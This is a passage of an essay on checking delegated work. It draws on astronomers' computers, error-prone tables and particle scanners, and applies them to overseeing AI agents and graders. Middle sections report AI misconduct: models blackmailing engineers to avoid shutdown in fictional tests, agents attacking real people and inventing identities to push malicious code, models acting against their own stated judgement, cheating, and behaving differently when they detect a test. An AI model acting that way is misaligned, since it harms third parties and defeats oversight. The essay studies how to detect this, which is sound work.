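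Trust of this kind can also make people less willing to accept a new check. Computed tomography (CT) scanning shows a fossil inside its rock, so researchers could use it to check a preparator's work. *Trust in technicians in paleontology laboratories* (Wylie, 2018) reports that scientists objected to replacing fossils with scans because they considered images more subjective than the fossils themselves. Wylie argues that they were also implicitly defending skilled people they trusted. The scientists may be right about the images, but researchers could keep the fossil and still use a scan to find mistakes in its preparation.

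### What carries over to an AI assistant

Some of these methods work better on AI systems than they did on people. A developer can give a model the same task a hundred times to see how often it cuts corners, which Boyle could not do with Papin. What people learn about one copy of a model also applies to other copies working under the same conditions. But people have little time to get to know each model. The agents in Anthropic's April study were copies of Claude Opus 4.6, and by August the company was using Opus 4.8.

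The developer usually vouches for its own model, which it also sells, and by the standards of Boyle's circle that interest would make its word suspect. A better reason to take Anthropic's reports seriously is that some of them count against its own product.

The larger difficulty is that vouching relies on character. Boyle had seen Papin work carefully in the chief experiments and inferred that he was careful in the others. That inference is sound only if character stays much the same from one situation to the next. People's characters are not perfectly stable either, but principals have a lifetime's experience of how people vary. They know far less about how a model's behaviour in conversation relates to its behaviour during two days of unsupervised research.

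*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most encouraging evidence. Anthropic had earlier placed models from several developers in fictional dilemmas, and some had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues found that training older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misconduct to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why.

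In the same study, training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its conduct in separate audits. A principal who saw only the test score could not have distinguished this model from one whose behaviour had improved more widely.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a related problem. They trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then gave them the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could still adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. Knowing how a model was taught to behave is therefore only a partial guide to what it will do in a new situation.

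Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, since some kinds of training can generalize widely even if many do not. Lindsey's view is the safer starting point for a principal. An assistant's good conduct in one setting should be treated as weak evidence of how it will behave in a very different one until somebody has checked its behaviour there.

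### When a model's word and conduct differ

A principal might also ask the model what it thinks of a proposed action. An incident in July 2026 gives a reason to doubt the value of the answer. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models that had access to the live internet. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source software project and invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. A human maintainer spotted the code and refused.

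The institute later replayed the scenario and published the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. When researchers asked Mythos 5 separately about the attack, it often said that attacking would be harmful, but it still attacked in the replayed test. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks.

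Boyle's two requirements for a witness help to explain why the answer was so little use. The separate question tested whether the model could recognise harm, which it often could, but not whether it would act on that judgement during a task. An employer interviewing a candidate has the same problem, but can usually ask previous employers how the candidate behaved. The closest equivalent for a model is a record of its conduct in similar work. Chen and colleagues' finding of cheating in 2.4% of their agents' methods is therefore more useful than anything the agents might have said about cheating.

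Even a record of conduct has to be long to reveal occasional misconduct. Misconduct occurred in about 8% of AISI's runs across all models. Someone who watched five of the 122 runs, chosen at random, would have had about a 65% chance of seeing none. Boyle attended the main experiments and a few others, so he would probably have missed misconduct this infrequent.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore be better conduct, and some may have occurred only because the models recognized a test.

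## Having the same work done twice and testing the result

A principal who cannot judge a worker's character can give the same job to two workers and compare the results. The comparison takes little skill when the results are columns of figures. However, it misses any mistake that both workers make.

### Maskelyne's computers and comparers

Nevil Maskelyne, who became Britain's Astronomer Royal in 1765, had the calculations done twice for the *Nautical Almanac*, an annual book of tables for finding longitude at sea. A navigator measured the angle between the moon and the sun or a star to work out the time at Greenwich. The difference from local time gave the ship's longitude. According to Colonial Williamsburg's *The story of Mary Edwards*, the navigator's calculation took more than four hours with an earlier handbook and about 30 minutes with the almanac, because other people had done most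 of the arithmetic in advance.

The Greenwich observatory did not have enough staff for that arithmetic, so Maskelyne paid human computers around Britain to do it at home. *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, by the historian Lorraine Daston (2017), describes how he organised them. Each computer received "precepts", or written rules, and printed forms that divided the calculation into steps and showed when to consult one of fourteen books of tables. A computer calculated a whole month of results, such as the moon's positions, at a time. An "anti-computer" calculated the same month, and a "comparer" checked the two sets against each other.

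Maskelyne hired two computers for the first half of each year and two for the second half, and a comparer corrected their mistakes. He paid by the piece, and in 1773 a computer earned £6 5s for each month of tables. Pay later rose with wartime inflation, reaching £225 for a computer and £250 for a comparer for a full almanac.

One of the computers hired in 1773 was John Edwards, a preacher and amateur astronomer. He died in 1784 after inhaling arsenic fumes while making a telescope mirror. His widow Mary, who had done nearly all of the work from the beginning, asked to continue it in her own name. Maskelyne's comparer could check a column of figures without knowing who had calculated it, whereas Boyle's readers would have wanted to know whose word they were taking. Mary Edwards was soon computing a full year of tables at a time, half of all the almanac's calculations.

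By 1793 the computers had worked so fast that the almanac was in print ten years ahead, which left plenty of time to find mistakes before sailors used it.

Payment by the month also gave computers a reason to copy. The historian Mary Croarken reports that Maskelyne dismissed computers who had copied from each other. Copying is hard for a comparer to spot, because copied sheets agree perfectly, as would the sheets of two excellent computers. A mistake that appears on both sheets is a sign of copying, since two people seldom make the same odd slip by accident, but a comparer who looks only for disagreements will never notice it.

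Baker, Dunn and colleagues report in *Manufacturing the Nautical Almanac* (2025) that the almanac's accuracy later attracted satire and criticism. They add that the work seems to have suffered after Maskelyne died in 1811, and that an Act of 1818 put it under new management. The system probably depended a good deal on Maskelyne, who ran it.

### What a second calculation gains

Copying matters so much because it removes the independence that makes double computation reliable. Suppose each computer gets 1% of the entries wrong, independently of the other. Both will then be wrong on 1% of 1% of the entries, or 1 in 10,000. The comparer will notice most of these because the two wrong figures will usually differ. If they match one time in ten, 1 entry in 100,000 will be wrong without anybody knowing.

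Now suppose one computer copies a tenth of the entries from the other. Every mistake in the copied entries appears on both sheets, so a tenth of 1% of all entries, or 1 in 1,000, will be wrong and undetected. The few shared mistakes in the remaining entries hardly change the total.

| Arrangement | Wrong and undetected | In a table of 200,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| One computer, no check | 1 in 100 | 2,000 |
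| Two computers working separately | 1 in 100,000 | 2 |
| Two computers, a tenth of entries copied | about 1 in 1,000 | about 200 |

More generally, let $p$ be the share of entries that one computer gets wrong, and let $r$ be the chance that the other has written the same wrong figure in such a place. The share that escapes is then

$$\text{undetected} = p \times r$$

In the example, $r$ is 0.001 when the computers work separately and about 0.1 when one copies a tenth of the entries. A principal could halve $p$ by hiring more careful computers, but that would do little to make up for an $r$ a hundred times larger.

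Copying can raise $r$, and so can correlated errors. Two honest computers who never meet can still make correlated errors, meaning that they tend to go wrong on the same items because of a shared cause.

### De Prony's tables and Lardner's warning

The French engineer Gaspard de Prony relied on duplicate calculation in a much larger project. In 1791 he began work on about 200,000 logarithms, to at least fourteen decimal places, as a monument to the new metric system. He had read Adam Smith on the division of labour in a pin factory, and he decided to "manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins".

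Daston describes three groups of workers. A few distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people trained in algebra turned the formulas into numbers that others could work with. Seventy or eighty workers, who knew only elementary arithmetic, then did the additions and subtractions at a rate of about 1,000 a day. The results filled seventeen folio volumes.

Dionysius Lardner, who lectured and wrote on science for the public, described the project in *The calculating engine* (1834), an *Edinburgh Review* article that Project Gutenberg lists under Charles Babbage's name. He wrote that two or more human computers calculated each number separately, and that the managers accepted it if the results agreed. He added that the computers who understood nothing beyond addition made the fewest errors.

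That remark suggests that a person can calculate accurately without understanding what the calculation is for. It also points to a gap in the check, because the people doing the additions received their starting numbers from the algebra group. If a starting number was wrong, two people adding carefully would have reached the same wrong answer, and neither knew enough to find it odd.

Lardner warned about mistakes in the arithmetic itself. He wrote that de Prony had often seen three or more computers, working separately, return the same figure, "and *that result wrong*". William Stratford, who ran the *Nautical Almanac* in Lardner's time, had also seen this happen more than once.

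The most detailed of Lardner's cases concerns a star called χ Cephei. Two people separately calculated its position for the Astronomical Society's catalogue and agreed on every figure. Stratford then examined the catalogue and found nothing wrong. The astronomer Francis Baily noticed something that did not fit and did the calculation himself, but he got the same wrong answer. He happened to see that he had made the same slip as the others only when he went through it again. Something about the calculation evidently made the mistake easy to make, since Baily made it even while looking for an error.

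Computers who work from the same materials can also make the same errors. Baily found more than 500 mistakes in the solar and lunar tables from which computers had long calculated the *Nautical Almanac*. The computer and the anti-computer would both have used any wrong number in those tables, so the comparer would have seen two identical results.

Lardner had reasons to make errors sound common. He was promoting Babbage's planned calculating machine, which was meant to eliminate them. *Automatic Computation*, a history of Babbage's work, reports that Babbage supplied most of the article's technical material and that the article did more than anything else to make errors in tables seem the main reason for building the machine. The Computer History Museum's *Dionysius Lardner* adds that Lardner had used such errors as a "dramatic device" in lectures to audiences whose hosts thought the mathematics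 too difficult. But he named the people involved, and for χ Cephei he cited the Astronomical Society's own memoirs. His cases are good evidence that separate computers sometimes agree on a wrong answer, though he gave no figures for how often this happened.

### When many tables agree

People who used mathematical tables often checked published tables against each other and took a number to be right if several tables agreed on it. Lardner shows that this method could fail badly.

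A comparison of logarithm tables for the national survey of Ireland found the same six errors in several apparently independent tables. Investigators then found them in thirteen sets published in London between 1633 and 1822, and in six more from Paris, Gouda, Avignon, Berlin and Florence. The six errors also appeared in a set owned by the Royal Society, which was in Chinese characters on Chinese paper and gave no indication that it had been copied from another work.

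The earliest table with the errors was Vlacq's, published at Gouda in 1628, and Lardner concluded that later authors had copied it or each other. He inferred that one of the six errors arose during printing, when two pieces of type, a 4 and an 8, came loose and stuck to the inking balls, and the printers put each back in the other's place.

Sixteen later sets of tables gave fewer decimal places and left out the two misplaced digits. Their last digit was still wrong, because their compilers had used the misplaced digits to round it. Only Vega's tables, Babbage's tables and the later editions of Callet's were free of this error. Choosing the value that most of the published tables gave would therefore have produced the wrong number.

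Babbage checked his logarithms with unusual care. His readers compared the proofs, number by number, with the tables of Callet, Hutton and Vega, and later with several others. A new set of readers made the last comparison. The sheets they read just before the printers cast the metal plates still contained 32 errors, and they found eight more after that. Many of the tables used for comparison derived from the same earlier tables, but Vega's was free of the six errors, so comparing the proofs with it could expose any of them that the other tables shared.

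Comparing two works that really were independent went better. The English calculator Taylor published tables of logarithms in 1792 while someone in France was preparing a similar work. The French author finished the calculations but gave up on publishing after learning of Taylor's book. Babbage later bought the manuscript, and a comparison with it revealed nineteen errors in Taylor's tables. By Lardner's count, eighteen came from carrying a digit wrongly from one column to the next. The French calculator had presumably made similar slips, but in other places, so the errors showed up as differences between the two works.

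Lardner advised having separate people do the same calculation, and he thought the check "still more decisive" if they used different methods. People who use different methods are less likely to make the same mistake.

### Testing a finished table by its differences

A checker can also test a finished table without recalculating any entries, because neighbouring entries in most tables change in a regular way. The table below gives the squares of the numbers from 1 to 7, with one mistake. The second row gives the difference between each entry and the next, and the third gives the differences between those differences.

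| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1 | 4 | 9 | 17 | 25 | 36 | 49 |
| First differences | 3 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 11 | 13 | |
| Second differences | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | | |

In a correct table of squares, every second difference is 2. Here the middle three are off by +1, −2 and +1. That pattern shows which entry is wrong and by how much. Each second difference combines three neighbouring entries:

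$$a_{n+1} - 2a_n + a_{n-1}$$

An entry that is too large by $e$ changes three consecutive sums, by $e$, $-2e$ and $e$. The −2 in the table therefore belongs to the fourth entry, which is 1 too large and should be 16.

Higher differences magnify a mistake further. Lardner's example of a table with regular differences is the fourth powers, 1, 16, 81, 256, 625 and so on, whose fourth differences are always 24. He used it to explain how Babbage's machine would build a table by repeated addition, but the same regularity can serve as a test. If somebody writes 626 instead of 625, the first five fourth differences become 25, 20, 30, 20 and 25, so an error of 1 in the table changes the middle difference by 6.

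The method would have caught some of Taylor's mistakes. His table gives the logarithm of the sine of an angle for every second of arc. Around 25 degrees and 5 minutes, each entry should be about 45 larger than the one before, in units of the last decimal place. In one spot Taylor's calculator forgot to carry a digit, and six entries in a row came out too small by 10. Every step within those six is still 45, but the step into the run is only about 35 and the step out of it is about 55. Anyone who subtracted each entry from the next would have seen irregular differences at both ends of the run.

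This test takes much less work than a second calculation, and it doesn't matter whether the computers copied from each other, because the table is compared with a rule that all such tables satisfy. But a wrong table can satisfy the rule too. Suppose the person who sets out the work writes $n^2 + n$ instead of $n^2$. The computers will produce 2, 6, 12, 20, 30, 42 and 56. Every entry is wrong, yet every second difference is exactly 2, as it should be. The test catches most slips in arithmetic because they are usually irregular, but it misses a wrong formula that changes all the entries in a regular way.

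A second computer would not help either if both used the same formula. An error in the formula can be found only by comparing the table with what it is supposed to describe. Astronomers could eventually do this by observing the moon. British and continental astronomers repeatedly replaced the tables of the moon's motion between 1776 and the 1830s, and Lardner expected observation to decide between the two latest sets. Developers of powerful AI systems cannot safely wait for later observations to reveal their errors.

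### Programs written twice

Engineers have tried duplicate work on software too. In "N-version programming", several people or teams write a program from the same specification, and the system compares the programs' outputs. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and explains that cost was a major obstacle, since N independent versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people have begun to experiment with N-version programming again.

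People who have the same program written more than once hope that different programmers will make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million test cases. The programs were individually quite reliable, but they failed together on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. The experiment measured the effect Lardner had observed. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who work on it separately tend to make mistakes on the same parts.

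### How often language models share errors

An AI developer can have a task done twice, or a hundred times, for very little money. Whether the copies are useful as a check depends on $r$, the chance that one makes the same mistake as another.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared mistakes among more than 350 language models. On one collection of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three equally likely wrong answers, they would agree by chance only a third of the time. Models with the same developer or basic design shared more errors. Large, accurate models also shared many errors, even when their developers and designs differed.

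The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. To get $r$, it must be multiplied by how often the second model is wrong when the first is. Suppose, for illustration, that this happens half the time, so $r$ is 0.3. If each model is wrong 1% of the time, 3 answers in 1,000 would be wrong and undetected. That is about three times as many as when one of Maskelyne's computers copied a tenth of the entries, even though neither model copied from the other.

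Goel, Strüber and colleagues took a closer look at the part played by chance in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of whether they think alike. Goel and colleagues corrected for this by comparing the agreement they observed with the agreement to be expected from two models of that accuracy whose errors were unrelated:

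$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}}$$

Two models might each be right 90% of the time on questions with three wrong answers. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 81% of the questions and would choose the same wrong answer on about 0.3%, so the expected agreement is roughly 81%. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is about 0.46, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every possible answer.

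Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made mistakes that were more alike, and that models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. In their experiments on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem that Wen and colleagues later gave to their agents, much of the student model's improvement depended on differences in what the teacher and student had learned.

Newer models have since overtaken the ones in both studies, so the exact figures are out of date. The trend is more worrying than any single figure. If models continue to share more of their mistakes as they improve, $p$ will fall while $r$ rises, and a second model will catch a smaller proportion of the remaining errors. These are also the errors people are least likely to notice by themselves.

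Neither study establishes why models from different companies err together. One likely reason is that developers train them on much of the same text. If so, a panel of five models may be like five logarithm tables copied from one source and published under different names, and a majority vote among them could be consistently wrong.

### Using duplicates in alignment research

The code reviewer in Chen and colleagues' August study was worth having even though it was a copy of the agent's own model. Language models give varied answers to the same question, so a fresh copy may catch a chance error. It is much less likely to catch an error caused by something both copies learned in training, such as incorrect information about what a benchmark measures.

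The forum in the April study was a sensible way to help the agents invent methods, but it let them read each other's work, which Maskelyne did not want his computers to do. The agents already tended to settle on similar ideas. If developers intend to use one agent's result to confirm another's, neither agent should be able to read the other's work first.

Lardner's advice about using different methods may be the most useful part of this history for AI developers. To find out whether training has made a model more honest, one agent could question the model in conversation while another examined its internal activity. People could provide a third check, since they make their own mistakes but learned about the world differently from a language model. All three checks might still share an error if everyone involved had the same mistaken idea of what honesty requires, but they would be less likely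 to share smaller errors.

Comparing the results is another difficulty. Maskelyne's comparer only had to check whether two numbers matched, and two agents' runs of the same experiment can be compared in roughly that way. But suppose a developer asks two agents whether an honesty score shows that a model will be honest with its users, and each returns ten pages of argument. They may reach the same conclusion for incompatible reasons, or different conclusions because they read the question differently. Somebody has to judge whether they agree, and on a fuzzy task that can be nearly as hard as answering the question. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it was for Maskelyne, though a principal can still use disagreement to decide where to look.

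### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can now test finished work very thoroughly without repeating it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, until then one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that every number at which the function equals zero has a real part of one half, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

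The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, and was too long for any person to read. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community of users certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein used separate computer checks to confirm both this proof and a shorter version of 76,000 lines that appeared on 25 November.

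In Lean, an author has to write out the statement and every step of its proof. A fairly small program called the kernel then tests each step against a fixed set of logical rules, so nobody has to judge whether the proof is convincing. If one step out of millions does not follow, the kernel rejects the proof. An author could cheat by assuming the desired conclusion, but Lean can list every assumption a proof depends on, and the list for a legitimate proof is short and familiar.

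This removes most of the difficulties that Maskelyne and de Prony faced. It makes no difference whether the author was careful, honest or human, or whether two authors copied from each other. The kernel could contain a mistake, but people have written other programs that check Lean proofs, and a false proof would have to pass all of them. Unlike Hardwig's B, someone who has run the checker on the Riemann proof does not have to rely on Alpöge or Claude, even though they may understand none of the argument.

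The kernel establishes that a formal statement follows from the rules, but somebody still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. This is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis. Lean's shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, has a formal version only a few lines long, and specialists can compare it with the hypothesis as mathematicians have understood it for more than a century.

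Even those few lines need care. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one there. The formal statement therefore excludes that point. Lean likewise treats any number divided by zero as zero. These conventions are harmless to people who know about them, but someone who doesn't could write a statement that looks right and get a valid proof of something other than what they meant.

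### What a proof could say about alignment

Nobody has a short formal definition of what it means for an AI system to be aligned. To prove that a model never deceives its users, a researcher would first have to define deception in terms of the model's numerical inputs and outputs. The definition would need to cover false statements, misleading true ones and significant omissions. It would also have to account for what the user already believes, because the same sentence can deceive one person and inform another. Experts would disagree about many of these choices, and the kernel would accept a definition based on any of them.

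A formal statement can also be true for a useless reason. Suppose a theorem says that every system meeting certain conditions will always obey an instruction to shut down. If the conditions contradict each other, no system meets them, and the theorem is true only because it applies to nothing. A proof checker will still accept a proof of it. People can guard against this by asking for an example of a system that meets the conditions and checking that it resembles the model they intend to use.

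A proof about a model applies to a mathematical description of the model and relies on assumptions about the situations it will meet. If the description leaves out a tool the model can use, or the assumptions leave out a kind of user, the model may do harm even though the proof is valid.

Machine-checked proof is therefore most useful for the parts of alignment research that people can already state exactly. One example is the file permission that protected Chen and colleagues' held-out questions. An AI agent could try to prove that the program enforcing such a rule will never let an agent through. The people in charge could run the checker themselves instead of trusting the agent's proof. They would still have to read the statement being proved closely, to see whether it covered every way of getting at the file, and decide for themselves whether the questions were a good test of the model.

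## Measuring how often an observer errs

Much scientific work produces nothing that anyone can recalculate or prove. When an observer notes the time at which a star crosses a wire in a telescope, for example, nobody can observe that crossing again to check the time. A principal can still find out how that person's observations usually differ from other people's. Astronomers used such comparisons to correct for consistent errors, and physicists later used them to estimate how many events their technicians had missed.

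### The dismissal of David Kinnebrook

In January 1796 Nevil Maskelyne dismissed his only assistant at the Greenwich observatory, David Kinnebrook, who had been timing stars about 0.8 seconds later than Maskelyne did.

Mollon and Perkins (1996), in *Errors of judgement at Greenwich in 1796*, describe the "eye-and-ear" method of timing a star. The telescope pointed along the north-south line, and five vertical wires crossed its field of view. As a star approached a wire, the observer looked at a clock that ticked once a second, then counted the ticks by ear. He noted how far the star was from the wire at the last tick before it crossed and at the first tick after. If it was two units short of the wire at one tick and three units past it at the next, it had crossed two-fifths of the way through that second. He repeated this at each wire and took the average.

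Maskelyne believed the method was accurate to about a tenth of a second. The observatory set its clock by these timings, and estimates of longitude depended on the clock, so an error of 0.8 seconds was serious. He wrote that Kinnebrook was "a diligent and useful assistant" in other respects, but had been making the error for a considerable time before Maskelyne noticed it, and seemed unlikely ever to get over it. Maskelyne took his own timings to be right and supposed that Kinnebrook had slipped into a confused method of his own.

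The two men also got on badly. Kinnebrook had broken a wire in the telescope, annoyed Maskelyne by writing to the astronomer William Herschel about a comet, and declined to court a woman Maskelyne was urging him to meet. Kinnebrook wrote home about that refusal, and Maskelyne dismissed him within two weeks. Mollon and Perkins conclude that the timing error was a sound pretext, though perhaps not the real reason.

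They also went back to the original observing book. It shows how consistent each man was, though not which was closer to the truth, because there is no independent record of when the stars crossed the wires. A star takes the same time to travel between evenly spaced wires, so variation in the recorded intervals comes largely from the observer. The median standard deviation of Maskelyne's intervals was 0.27 seconds in May 1794. Kinnebrook's was 0.35 seconds that October and 0.46 a year later, when he was also rounding most of his readings instead of estimating tenths of a second.

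Kinnebrook was therefore late compared with Maskelyne and also increasingly erratic. These faults need different corrections. A principal who knows that an assistant is always 0.8 seconds late can subtract 0.8 seconds from every reading, but no single correction works for readings that are sometimes early and sometimes late. Averaging many readings helps, as long as the errors are not all in the same direction.

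Maskelyne later hired Kinnebrook to calculate for the *Nautical Almanac* at home, where a comparer could check his figures.

### Bessel's comparisons

Friedrich Bessel, director of the observatory at Königsberg in Prussia, read about the dismissal in a German history of the Greenwich observatory published in 1816. At first he thought a careful observer could avoid such errors. In 1819 he told a colleague that people could teach themselves to time stars correctly, and that he had taken great trouble to do so, according to letters cited in *Constant differences* (Hoffmann, 2007).

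Bessel then compared his timings with those of another astronomer, Walbeck, who timed stars 1.041 seconds later on average. Bessel thought this figure was uncertain by only a few hundredths of a second. The gap was larger than the one that had led to Kinnebrook's dismissal, and Bessel and Walbeck were both experienced. Bessel also reasoned that Kinnebrook must have wanted to bring his timings closer to Maskelyne's, so the difference was probably involuntary.

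Astronomers came to call it the "personal equation", an equation in this sense being a correction. Suppose a star crosses the wire at time $T$, and two observers record it late by $e_1$ and $e_2$. The difference between their readings is

$$(T + e_1) - (T + e_2) = e_1 - e_2$$

Subtracting one observer's recorded time from another's cancels the true time, so astronomers could measure the difference between the two observers' errors, $e_1 - e_2$, without knowing when the star had crossed. For the same reason, the comparison cannot show how late either observer is. Rogers, in *On the Variability of Personal Equation in Transit Observations*, calls this difference the relative personal equation and each person's own error the absolute one.

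Differences of this kind can be added. In May 1823 Bessel wrote to his colleague Struve that Walbeck was 1.02 seconds later than Bessel himself, and that Struve was 0.22 seconds earlier than Walbeck. Struve should therefore be 0.80 seconds later than Bessel. A third astronomer, Argelander, was 1.22 seconds later than Bessel, so he and Struve ought to differ by 0.42 seconds. Argelander was about to visit Struve, so they could test the prediction directly.

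By July, Bessel had concluded that the differences were not constant. He wrote to Struve that their timings might be 1.2 seconds apart within a few years. He was now sure that he and at least two of the other three observers were not observing correctly.

Bessel had turned Kinnebrook's fault into something a principal could measure and allow for. Astronomers did not immediately start monitoring every observer, however. Hoffmann argues that they could usually avoid the problem by simple means. If one person times all the stars and is always a second late, the intervals between the stars are still correct. Another astronomer, Nicolai, concluded in 1821 that two observers should not relieve each other in the middle of a series. Hoffmann found only twelve measurements of the differences between observers from 1823 to 1832, and only four of them were part of regular astronomical work.

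### Measurement and discipline at Greenwich

A rule against changing observers is hard to keep in a large observatory, where several assistants share the work. George Airy, Astronomer Royal from 1835 to 1881, increased both the staff and their workload. According to Emily Winterburn, he made them clock in and out, as Victorian factory workers did.

Schaffer (1988), in *Astronomers Mark Time*, argues that the managers of the great observatories dealt with the personal equation through "vigilant surveillance of subordinate observers", a division of labour and more mechanical methods of observing. He disputes the account given by historians of psychology, in which astronomers were helpless until psychologists explained the error in the laboratory. The managers needed to know how late an assistant's timings were and whether that amount had changed, but they did not need to know the cause.

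An electric chronograph removed part of the observer's task. Belteki's *Overseeing the Production of Space and Time* describes how observers using the Airy Transit Circle, the telescope Airy designed for timing stars, changed from eye and ear to eye and touch. An observer pressed a key when the star reached a wire, and the chronograph marked the moment on a moving sheet of paper, so observers no longer had to count ticks and estimate fractions. They could still press the key early or late.

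Observers also had to travel so that astronomers could compare observatories. Two observatories can find their difference in longitude by timing the same stars, but a difference between the observers looks exactly like a difference in longitude. In 1883 the astronomer Pietro Baracchi visited each of the Australian observatories to compare himself with its main observer. Museums Victoria reports that the differences were typically no more than a quarter to a third of a second. At the equator, an error of a quarter of a second would put an observatory more than 100 metres from its true position.

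After Airy's time, Greenwich also had a Personal Equation Machine. Such machines moved an artificial star across the wires and recorded the actual time it crossed, so astronomers could measure each person's absolute error. *Friday May 18, 1894* (RH, 2009) quotes an 1887 description by William Christie, Airy's successor. Christie wanted to know how the error changed with the star's speed, direction and brightness, and whether it differed for the edge of the sun or moon, so one correction per person was evidently not always enough.

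AI developers could use the same method for models that grade other models. If people and an AI grader both score a few hundred conversations, and the grader's scores are consistently half a point higher, the developer can subtract half a point. But some of a grader's biases depend on what it grades. Goel and colleagues found that models give higher scores to models similar to themselves, so a correction measured on one developer's models could be wrong for another's. The developer would have to measure the bias again for each kind of model and whenever the grader changed.

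### Film scanners

People who searched photographs for rare particle tracks could miss an event altogether, which left no reading to correct, whereas an observer who recorded a star late had still produced one.

Creţu's *Human Computers as Instruments* describes how the physicist Cecil Powell, working in Bristol, recorded particles in nuclear emulsions, photographic plates sensitive enough to show the tracks of individual particles. One plate of four square centimetres could hold about 1,700 tracks and take 60 hours to examine. From 1939 Powell built up a team of "scanners", mostly young women without training in physics, who searched the plates under microscopes and noted the position of each event with a short description and a drawing. They worked seven hours a day, with twenty-minute breaks in the morning and afternoon, and the work strained their eyes.

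Bubble chambers later produced far more pictures. A charged particle leaves a trail of bubbles in the chamber's liquid, and cameras photograph the trail from several angles. Google Arts & Culture's *Projection and measuring machines at CERN* reports that dozens of women worked as scanners at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and elsewhere between the 1960s and the mid-1980s. Rosenfeld's *Digital Computer Analysis of Data from Hydrogen Bubble Chambers at Berkeley* reports that a typical experiment there ran for about a month and produced around 10,000 events to measure. Physicists or technicians searched the film for specified events, such as all interactions involving "strange" particles, and recorded each one in a scan book with its photograph number.

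Physicists could use those numbers to check the scanners. They could have a second person scan the same film without seeing the first person's list, then compare the two lists photograph by photograph. Someone looked again at the events that only one scanner had recorded, to decide whether they were real. Maskelyne had checked calculations in the same way, by having them done twice. A second scan also let physicists estimate how many events both scanners had missed.

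### Estimating what both scanners missed

Suppose the film contains $N$ real events. The first scanner finds a fraction $p$ of them and the second finds a fraction $q$. The first list then has $A = pN$ events and the second has $B = qN$. If the scanners miss events independently, the second will find the same fraction $q$ of the events on the first list as of all the others, so the number found by both will be $C = pqN$. Multiplying $A$ by $B$ and dividing by $C$ removes the unknown fractions:

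$$\frac{A \times B}{C} = \frac{pN \times qN}{pqN} = N$$

If the first scanner finds 90 events, the second finds 80, and 72 appear on both lists, then $N$ is 90 × 80 / 72, or 100. Together the scanners found 90 + 80 − 72 = 98 events, so neither found the other 2.

The same figures give each scanner's efficiency, the share of real events that the scanner finds. The first found 72 of the 80 events on the second's list, or 90%. The second found 72 of the 90 on the first's list, or 80%. Physicists could have part of the film scanned twice and apply the efficiencies to the rest, which took less work than scanning everything twice.

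Ecologists use the same formula to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then count the marked fish in a second catch. Hans Geiger applied the formula in the 1920s to people counting flashes on a screen. Hughes says controversies later in the decade brought this counting technique into doubt.

The estimate is unreliable when the lists barely overlap. If two scanners find 10 events each and share one, the formula gives 100, but if they share two, it gives 50. False events also distort the estimate. A scratch that only one scanner mistakes for a track lengthens that scanner's list without adding to the overlap, so the estimate is too high unless someone removes the scratch from the list first.

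### Events that are hard for everyone

The assumption of independence causes a more serious problem. A collision that barely moves the struck proton leaves a very short track, which any scanner may overlook. Suppose 50 of the 100 events on the film are easy, and both scanners always find them. The other 50 are hard, and each scanner finds a hard event half the time. On average, the results would be as follows.

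| | Easy events | Hard events | All events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really on the film | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by each scanner | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Found by both | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| Found by at least one | 50 | 37.5 | 87.5 |
| Estimate from A × B / C | 50 | 50 | 90 |

Applied to all the events, the formula estimates a total of 90. The scanners found 87.5, so they seem to have missed only 2.5, when they really missed 12.5. The estimate leaves out four-fifths of the missed events. The scanners agree so often on the easy events that they appear more efficient on the hard ones than they are.

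Let $p$ and $q$ now be the two scanners' chances of finding a particular event, which differ from one event to the next, and let $\bar{p}$ and $\bar{q}$ be their averages over all the events. In a large sample the estimate will be close to
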